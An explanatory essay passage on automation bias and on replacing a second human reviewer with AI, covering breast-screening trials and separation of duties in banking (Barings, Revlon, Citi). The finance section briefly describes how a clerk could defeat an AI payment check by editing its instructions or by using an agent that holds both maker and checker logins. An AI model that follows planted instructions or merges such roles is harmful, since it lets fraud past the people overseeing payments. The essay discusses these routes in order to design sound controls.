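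Experts make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from clearly normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

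These numbers compare right suggestions with wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the gap could come from right suggestions helping people rather than wrong ones hurting them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that bad advice can sway experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

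*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss what a commercial AI product has missed, which is the crucial quantity for merged review. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader missed 29% of these without AI and 61% with it.

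The same readers did better with AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did when the AI showed prompts with low suspicion scores. The low scores may have reassured them. The researchers suggest that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since people may dismiss false alarms themselves.

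Another possible explanation is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also lead them to catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The study can't rule this out because no group read the set twice without AI. The eye-tracking results fit automation bias, since readers made fewer fixations per second on the cancers the AI had missed, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44. Because the study had ten readers and a test set deliberately filled with AI errors, the doubling should be treated as a warning and not used in a risk calculation.

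Experience protected people much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers checked brain scans for weak, bulging blood vessels. The AI had wrongly flagged some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as normal without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each group made only 30 ratings in each condition, so this doesn't show that experts are immune. The finding fits the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

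The aneurysm study also concerns a different mistake from the one Taib and colleagues found most harmful. When an AI flags something wrongly, the reader can look at the marked spot and use their own knowledge to reject it, but to catch something the AI missed, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI had not been there.

### When the machine writes the answer

Most of these experiments used aids that gave an alert, a mark on an image or a rating. An assistant built on a language model may also give an explanation, and checking the explanation can take nearly as much work as solving the problem from scratch.

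*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who got the unaltered recommendations. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

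About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But half the cases in the altered set contained serious planted errors, which is far from normal use. The trial also had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or whether the training helped somewhat.

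People can also reach the right judgement and then fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside incorrect risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases that they put in the right BI-RADS category, they still followed the AI by changing their recommendation for the patient. An organisation that tested only whether reviewers recognised a problem would miss this deference.

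The closest experiment to office work is probably *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, copying the kinds of error language models had made on the same task. Workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what counted as valid, even though those rules were on the screen.

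A person who checks an assistant's work against the source may therefore be good at catching copying errors but bad at catching errors of interpretation. No group worked without suggestions, so some of the difficulty may have come from the task itself. Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers noticeably more careful with the rest.

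Effort also mattered. Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference. Cymek found that individual feedback restored people's effort, but a small chance of winning 75 pence is a much weaker form of accountability than knowing that someone will look at your results.

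A colleague's advice may mislead people about as much as a machine's. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A nurse who hears the expected dose before checking it and an analyst who reads an AI's verdict before opening the evidence have much the same problem. So it would be unfair to compare an assistant with an ideal colleague who has no influence on the reviewer.

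### How people with AI compare with people alone

In these experiments, researchers deliberately made the machine wrong, so the results can't show whether using one is worthwhile overall. An average over many experiments is better for that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better when working alone.

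In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

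A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, shows how the second result can arise. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what the model got right. The trial did not establish why, but Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not necessarily solve this problem, because people could still reject its correct answers.

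The averages suggest that one reviewer with an assistant will usually do better than the same reviewer alone, which is encouraging for merged review. They don't directly show whether the assisted reviewer does better than two people. The experiments also varied enormously, and many measured speed or creative quality rather than how many errors got through. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first comparison, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

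Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. That would make sense if people are more likely to copy the machine when both do the same part of a task. But the researchers looked at many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the finding needs further research before it can serve as a rule for designing reviews.

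### When two people check the same machine

An organisation worried about automation bias could keep both reviewers and give each of them the assistant. Skitka tested something similar in a second study, with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, all using the same kind of aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals on either measure.

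If two people each missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and their misses were independent, both would miss only about 0.6 of the same events. The pairs evidently missed far more than this. But the study was not a very fair test of a second checker. Only the student acting as pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to persuade the pilot to act. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems while watching for events. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

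When two people read the same AI output, it alerts neither of them to problems the AI missed, and each can rely on the other as well as on the AI. Taib and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Readers without AI missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so if two such readers made independent mistakes, both would miss about 8%. Readers with AI missed 61%, so under the same assumption two of them would both miss about 37%, which is more than a single reader without AI missed.

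The real figures would probably be higher for both pairs, since some cancers are hard for everyone. The calculation also covers only the cancers that the AI missed. A good AI would miss few, and two readers using it might do better on the cancers it flags. Still, a second reader adds much less protection against the AI's mistakes when both readers use it than when one looks without it.

The problem can also be hard to notice, because two people who accept the same suggestion will agree with each other. Beck and colleagues note that several studies of AI-assisted labelling measured quality by how often human reviewers agreed, which can make the work look better than it is. They also cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people who worked from scratch made more random errors, which a second person is more likely to catch.

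A second reader of the same AI output is more useful when the first reader has dismissed a correct warning. The second reader still sees the warning and may take it seriously, particularly if the first has not told them it is a false alarm.

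## Replacing one of two readers in mammography screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence on replacing a second human check with a machine. Researchers have tested this on large numbers of women in working clinics, and most studies compared it with two human readers rather than one. Researchers also follow the women up to see who developed cancer after a normal result, so they can count at least some of the errors that were missed at screening.

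### Double reading and arbitration

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure at a Stockholm hospital. Staff take two X-ray views of each breast. Two radiologists then read the images without seeing each other's verdict, and each calls them normal or abnormal. If both choose normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either chooses abnormal, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a biopsy.

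This discussion is known as consensus or arbitration. Among 55,581 women at the hospital, the two radiologists flagged 4,104 between them. Arbitration cut this to 1,629 recalls, and 250 of the recalled women had cancer.

Services differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres, one of which arbitrates only when the readers disagree, while the other arbitrates every proposed recall. Only one of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used blind second reading, in which the second reader doesn't see the first reader's verdict.

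Arbitrators see only the images that at least one reader has flagged. If both readers miss a cancer, nobody discusses it, however good the arbitrators are. Let b be the share of cancers that neither reader flags, and r the share of flagged cancers that arbitration wrongly dismisses. Then:

escape rate = b + (1 − b)·r

Perfect arbitration would reduce r to zero, but the escape rate would still be b, so arbitration can't correct for a cancer that both readers miss. It can correct a false alarm that both raise, but only where every proposed recall goes to arbitration.

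In eye screening, specialists can correct a much larger share of an AI's false alarms than of its misses. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated a process in which an AI system and one specialist read each photograph of a retina and a second specialist settled disagreements. For age-related macular degeneration, this corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms, depending on which specialists took part, but only 3% to 30% of its misses. To correct a miss, both specialists had to spot the disease, and they often disagreed about macular degeneration. For diabetic retinopathy, where they agreed much more, the process corrected about half of the AI's misses. The simulation used verdicts that the specialists had already given separately, so a real discussion might have done better or worse.

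### Three places to put the AI

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sort the ways of adding AI into three designs.

| Design | What the AI does | People who read each image before any arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | Gives one of the two verdicts | One |
| Triage | Scores the image and decides how many people read it | None, one or two |
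| Marks for every reader | Highlights suspicious areas but has no vote | Two, where double reading is the norm |

The review combined 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. With AI as an independent reader, screening found about as many cancers as double reading did (a ratio of 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.05). Using AI for triage also found about as many, with 11% fewer recalls. Only two of the studies were prospective trials. Two more compared results before and after clinics started showing radiologists the AI's marks, and the other nine simulated the new workflow on old images, where the AI could not change anyone's behaviour.

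One of the simulations shows why the independent-reader design needs arbitration. In it, a clinic recalled every woman flagged by either the AI or the single radiologist. This found the same number of cancers as double reading, but it could have raised the recall rate from 13% to as much as 25%.

Showing the AI's marks to both readers saves no readings, and the evidence for it is weaker. At a Spanish clinic that did this, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. It also exposes both readers to the same AI mistakes.

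### AI as one of two independent readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists and an AI system independently read every woman's images. Images flagged by any of the three went to arbitration, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and marks. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
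|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Screening found a net 11 more cancers when AI replaced the second radiologist. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, but missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged. In all, the AI missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, so its strengths and weaknesses differed from theirs.

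The number of women sent to arbitration rose by 21%, but the number recalled fell by 4%, because most of the additional flags were dismissed in arbitration. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the change would save far more time than it added.

Arbitrators may have dismissed the AI's flags too readily. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, but just 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. The trial's figures imply that 22% (19 of 87) of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled under ordinary double reading. This suggests that arbitrators needed more convincing to act on an AI flag, but it doesn't show how many of the women they chose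 not to recall had cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators leaned towards dismissing these flags because they knew two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong. In a clinic that had replaced one radiologist with the AI, only one colleague would have seen nothing wrong, so the trial may have underestimated the AI.

The trial's main gap is that it couldn't count the cancers all three readers missed, because only women with a positive result had further tests. These are the shared errors that matter most. Later follow-up can find some of them, but it can't compare the different pairs of readers fairly, because every woman had the benefit of all three. The hospital's 11 radiologists were also very experienced, with a median of 17 years, and the AI's maker paid part of the trial's costs.

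### What arbitration does with the AI's findings

Warren and colleagues studied arbitration more closely, using images from 45,602 British women with more than three years of follow-up. One arm used the verdicts of each woman's two original readers. The other replaced the second reader's verdict with that of an AI system from Google, where several of the researchers worked. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases.

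The follow-up counted cancers found at the original screening, between screenings, or at the next screening. Many of the later cancers would have been very hard or impossible to see on the original images, so even good readers would miss a large share.

| What happened to the 723 cancers | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader flagged the images | 44.3% | 34.6% |
| A reader flagged them, but arbitration dismissed them | 7.7% | 16.2% |
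| Arbitration led to a recall, or the readers' agreement did | 48.0% | 49.2% |

The AI made it less likely that both readers would miss a cancer, but arbitration lost most of this gain. In the notation above, b fell from 44.3% to 34.6%, while r rose from about 14% to 25%. For interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a normal result, the share flagged by at least one reader rose from 15.4% to 32.4% with AI. After arbitration, the shares were 5.9% without AI and 8.8% with it, too close to show a clear difference.

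The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, but they didn't simply ignore good advice. In 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators could also compare the images with earlier ones, which the AI didn't use, and a lump that hasn't changed for years looks less worrying. They correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had recalled a healthy woman.

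Simulations that leave out human arbitration can make AI look much better. Kelly and colleagues, who used the same version of the AI at five British services, estimated that replacing the second reader with it would find about 18% more cancers. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, which wasn't a significant difference. The studies covered different groups of women, but a manager who relied on the simulation alone could easily expect too much from the AI.

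The amount of additional arbitration also depends on which cases a service already arbitrates. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrations rose by 142%. At the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall, it rose by 22%, from a much higher starting point. Total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. The staff who save time may not be those who do the additional arbitration, since some services let radiographers read images but not arbitrate.

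A service also cannot assume that the AI will behave as it did in testing. Kelly and colleagues ran it in the background at two services after setting its threshold using images from 2016. It flagged 11% and 12% of women, while the first human readers flagged 4% and 5%. The researchers had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. If the AI's results had counted, the arbitrators would have had to review many false alarms, which could have made them even quicker to dismiss its flags.

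### When a person reads after the AI

In the workflows above, the AI and the human readers gave their verdicts separately. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a cheaper arrangement in which the AI reads first and a radiologist then sees its marks and makes the final decision. Four radiologists each read images from 220 women, of whom 85 had cancer. A random half of the images came with an AI's marks and the rest with marks from one of five other radiologists. The researchers also randomized whether the second reader knew if the marks came from the AI or a radiologist.

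The final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a person had. Much of the difference came from false alarms. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the human first readers, but at that threshold it correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for people.

With first readings of equal accuracy, however, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if the first reading came from the AI. They were especially good at rejecting its false alarms. Telling them the source of the first reading also helped, raising the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. This is more encouraging than the result from Dratsch and colleagues, who found that wrong AI ratings swayed even very experienced radiologists. The second readers here may have been more sceptical because they had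 seen the AI's accuracy figures and common mistakes beforehand.

Second readers, sceptical of the AI, dismissed 13 cancers that it had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked. Screening found 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did. The dismissals seem to account for the whole difference, since without them the AI-first figure would have been about 92%.

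Second readers were also poor at finding what the first reader had missed. Across both arms, first readers missed cancers in 52 readings, and second readers found only 20 of them. Second readers missed 62% of these cancers, compared with 12% of all cancers, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 5. Some of these cancers were hard to see, but the second readers had also seen the first reader's marks, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. A service that uses this process for every image still records two readings, but it gives up the blind second check that might have caught more of the first reader's misses.

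The experiment was small, included far more cancers than normal screening does, and gave readers no earlier images for comparison. It is therefore better evidence about how people treat an AI's verdict than about how many cancers a clinic would find. One of the researchers also worked for the AI's maker.

### One reader or two, depending on the score

The largest randomised test, a Swedish trial called MASAI, used triage. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis omitted 19 of them.

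In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière set out what happened next:

| AI score | Readers | AI marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | No |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | Yes |
| 10 | Two radiologists | Yes |

Women in the top 1% of risk were recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. The trial kept double reading for the images most likely to show cancer and used one reader for the rest. If about a tenth of examinations score 10 and are read twice, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the screen-reading workload fell by 44%.

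The results were good. The detection rates come from that earlier analysis, as given in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

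The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not become much more common. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase as large as 20% but doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although some reports treated the 12% as a proven benefit. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers presented these comparisons only as descriptive.

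Sensitivity improved by a statistically significant amount, with the miss rate falling from about 26% to 19.5%. Most of this change came from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a more favourable view of the extra detections because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should help to settle which view is right.

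MASAI can't show which part of the new workflow helped. Women in the AI group had fewer readers on average, but their radiologists also saw AI marks on the riskier images and followed a special rule for the riskiest 1%. The marks may have helped enough to outweigh the loss of a reader, or losing the reader may have done no harm on low-risk images. To separate these effects, a trial would need groups with the same marks but different numbers of readers.

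AI-STREAM, a Korean study included in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, suggests that the marks matter. With AI, single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. But the study compared one reader with one assisted reader, so it can't show that an assisted reader matches two people.

For the same reason, MASAI doesn't support having one radiologist with an AI assistant read every image. The trial kept a second reader for examinations scoring 10, and a clinic that dropped that reader would lose this protection. The result also doesn't rule out automation bias. Readers may have become worse at finding the cancers that the AI missed, as they did in Taib and colleagues' study, and the trial could still have had the same result if the AI missed few cancers and helped with enough of the others.

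The trial's setting also limits how widely its result applies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists in one country. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, whereas Britain invites them every three years, which leaves more time for a missed cancer to grow.

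### Newer British trials

British researchers have also tried using AI to catch what both human readers missed. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), known as the GEMINI study, 10,889 women in Aberdeen had standard double reading while an AI system ran in the background. If the AI flagged a woman whom the standard process had not recalled, radiologists looked again.

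They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that the usual process found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration. Both readers had apparently cleared the other seven, so those cases would never have gone to ordinary arbitration. Most of the additional reviews took less than 30 seconds.

De Vries and colleagues then simulated a way to offset the work added by this extra check. The AI would replace the second reader only if neither it nor the first reader flagged a woman for recall. Otherwise, a second person would read the images as usual. Together with the live additional review, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It would have cut readings by up to 31%, or by 19% if three people took part in each additional review. Because the reduction in reading was only simulated,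 the study can't show whether first readers would become less careful once they knew a machine was usually the only other reader. Follow-up for interval cancers is also still to come.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. It will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers and will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in Ghana's *New Statesman*. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that the technology won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

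### Readers' skill over the years

None of these trials shows what happens to radiologists who work this way for a decade. MASAI recruited women for less than two years and randomised the women, not the radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any gradual change in their skill would affect both and wouldn't show up in the comparison. The experienced readers in ScreenTrustCAD had learned to read mammograms long before they worked with AI, so their results may not apply to radiologists who train with it.

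Radiologists' skill could decline or improve. A radiologist who reads 44% fewer images gets less practice, and one who rarely reads without AI may become worse at searching an unmarked image. But radiologists could use the time saved for difficult cases, and could learn from cancers that the AI found and they missed, if someone tells them the outcome. Warren and colleagues recommend giving readers this feedback.

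Clinics will still need people who can read mammograms without AI. The AI in Warren and colleagues' study couldn't process images from 8.7% of women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images, and those women would still need two human readers. Everyone else would too if the system failed or a new X-ray machine made its scores unreliable. A service that has cut its staff to match the lower workload may then have too few readers, even if none of them has lost any skill.

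## Splitting the power to act in finance

A second radiologist only has to catch what the first one missed, but a bank also has to plan for an employee who deliberately enters a false payment.

### How a payment passes through two people

Suppose a bank owes a supplier £48,000. A clerk, called the maker, types in the amount and the supplier's name and account number, and the software holds the payment. A second employee, the checker, compares it with the invoice and either approves it or sends it back. Someone with a separate permission then releases the money, although in many teams the checker's approval also releases it. The software enforces the split by rejecting any approval from the login that created the payment.

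Suppose the clerk invents a supplier and enters their own account number. The checker will look for an invoice and find none. To get the money out, the clerk has to recruit the checker, forge an invoice, or get the checker's password. Recruiting is dangerous because the checker may refuse and report it, and a checker who agrees will want a share and can confess later. People who say that maker–checker control forces fraudsters to collude are assuming that the checker looks at evidence the maker can't easily forge and that nobody shares passwords.

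Other permissions matter as much as these. A clerk who can enter payments and create user accounts can set up a fake user to approve the payments. One who can enter payments and reconcile the bank statements can hide a theft. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) therefore tells organisations to consider all their systems when deciding which duties to separate. It also says that different staff should administer access rights and audit records.

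### Why a more accurate assistant does not replace the second person

An AI assistant that compared every payment with its invoice and missed only 1% of false ones would give the clerk excellent protection against typing errors. But a thief whose forged invoice fails can change it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, the thief would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a thief who learned from each rejection might need far fewer. A human checker would become suspicious long before the hundredth forged invoice. An AI could offer similar protection if it reported its rejections to somebody other than the clerk.

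A clerk who can edit the assistant's instructions doesn't need to forge anything, since one added line could tell it to treat a certain supplier as already verified. If the clerk also releases payments, they can ignore what the assistant reports. Making the assistant more accurate won't prevent either of these.

| Arrangement | What a dishonest clerk needs in order to steal |
|---|---|
| The clerk enters payments and a colleague releases them | The colleague's help, mistake or password |
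| The clerk enters and releases payments, using an assistant they control | Nothing more |
| The clerk enters and releases payments, but an AI that other people control can block them | A way past the AI, or help from someone who controls it |
| The clerk enters payments and a colleague releases them after reading only an AI summary | The colleague's help, or a way to mislead the AI |

The arrangement in the third row works only if the clerk cannot change the AI's instructions, the data it reads or the record of its decisions. This leaves considerable power with the people who run the AI. An administrator who can both rewrite the AI's instructions and enter payments is in much the same position as a clerk who works alone.

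In the last row, the colleague never looks at the invoice, so a forgery that fools the AI will probably fool the colleague too.

NIST's principle of least privilege limits users, and software acting for them, to the access the job requires. NIST warns that a program with more power than the person running it can indirectly give that person the extra power. This is a particular concern with AI agents, which often inherit a user's permissions. An agent that can use both the maker's and the checker's logins has merged the two roles, even if the software still records two names.

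### Barings: one person on both sides of the trade

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at a small subsidiary in Singapore. The British government published the findings of an official inquiry that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the findings.

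Nick Leeson ran the subsidiary and was its head trader. Barings had authorised him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. He also controlled the back office, the staff who process and record trades, so he could alter the records of his own trades. He kept the losses in secret accounts.

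| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than £20 million |
| End of 1994 | More than £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million |

The Barings group's recorded capital was only about £350 million. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the group might have survived if someone had discovered the losses at the end of 1994. Its draft accounts for that year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, but the unrecorded losses for 1994 alone came to £185 million.

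A separate back office would have made this much harder, because someone else would have compared Leeson's reports with the exchanges' records. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson should lose responsibility for the back office (Hansard, 1995). Barings did not carry out the recommendation. The subsidiary's external auditor nevertheless judged its controls satisfactory.

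Besides failing to separate duties in Singapore, Barings sent Leeson money from London without independently checking his requests or matching them to known trades. Managers in London believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million, and didn't ask why. They also didn't question how a supposedly low-risk business could be so profitable. Even a separate back-office manager might not have stopped Leeson if that manager reported to him or trusted him as readily as London did. Barings is a clear example of undivided control, but the inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone.

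An AI assistant under Leeson's control would probably have changed little, because he was falsifying the records it would have checked his trades against. An AI controlled by managers in London might have helped a great deal. According to Hansard, London had some information about the account in which Leeson hid his losses, but nobody analysed it. An AI could have done that analysis and compared the funding requests with the exchanges' own figures every day. Someone in London would still have had to be willing to act on an awkward result.

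### Revlon: three approvals and one misunderstanding

Dividing power does much less to prevent honest mistakes. In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders interest. Instead it sent them about $900 million, including all the principal, which was not due for years.

Three people had approved the transfer. According to the trial court's 2021 judgment, the bank's loan software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and then to divert the principal to an internal account by entering that account's number in three fields. The maker filled in only one of them, believing that this was enough, and the other two approvers believed the same.

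This is an extreme case of shared error. The three employees may each have checked carefully, but their shared misunderstanding made the wrong entry look right. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. Requiring more than one person to send the money made no difference because nobody was trying to steal.

Citibank took more than two years to get the money back. Choate (2022), a law firm's account of the appeal, reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while fund managers holding more than $500 million refused. The trial court let them keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

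A good assistant might have done better here than another colleague. It could have worked out what the entry would do and told the staff that about $900 million was about to leave the bank, contradicting what all three believed. But it would have had to reason from how the software really behaved. An assistant that learned the task from the team's notes or past entries could easily have picked up the same misunderstanding.

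### The $81 trillion credit: a different kind of evidence

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) describes what happened, based on an internal account and people familiar with the incident.

A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments, totalling $280, to an account in Brazil. Citi soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand in a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them as required. A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error, and the bank scheduled it for the start of business the next day.

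A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the entry 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later, and no money left Citi.

The employee who found the mistake was looking at its effect on the accounts, while the earlier two were handling the transaction itself. That probably explains why the third employee caught it more than any difference in care does, because a balance that is wrong by trillions stands out even to someone who has never seen the back-up screen. The overnight wait gave people time to catch the error, but nobody did.

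Citi disputes that it was ever in serious danger. In *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), the bank describes the mistake as an entry between two of its own ledger accounts. It says that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. Citi did not confirm the amount. If it is right about those controls, an automatic block would have stopped the payment even though two people missed the error. A fixed limit on the size of an entry is a very simple control, and it would work here without AI.

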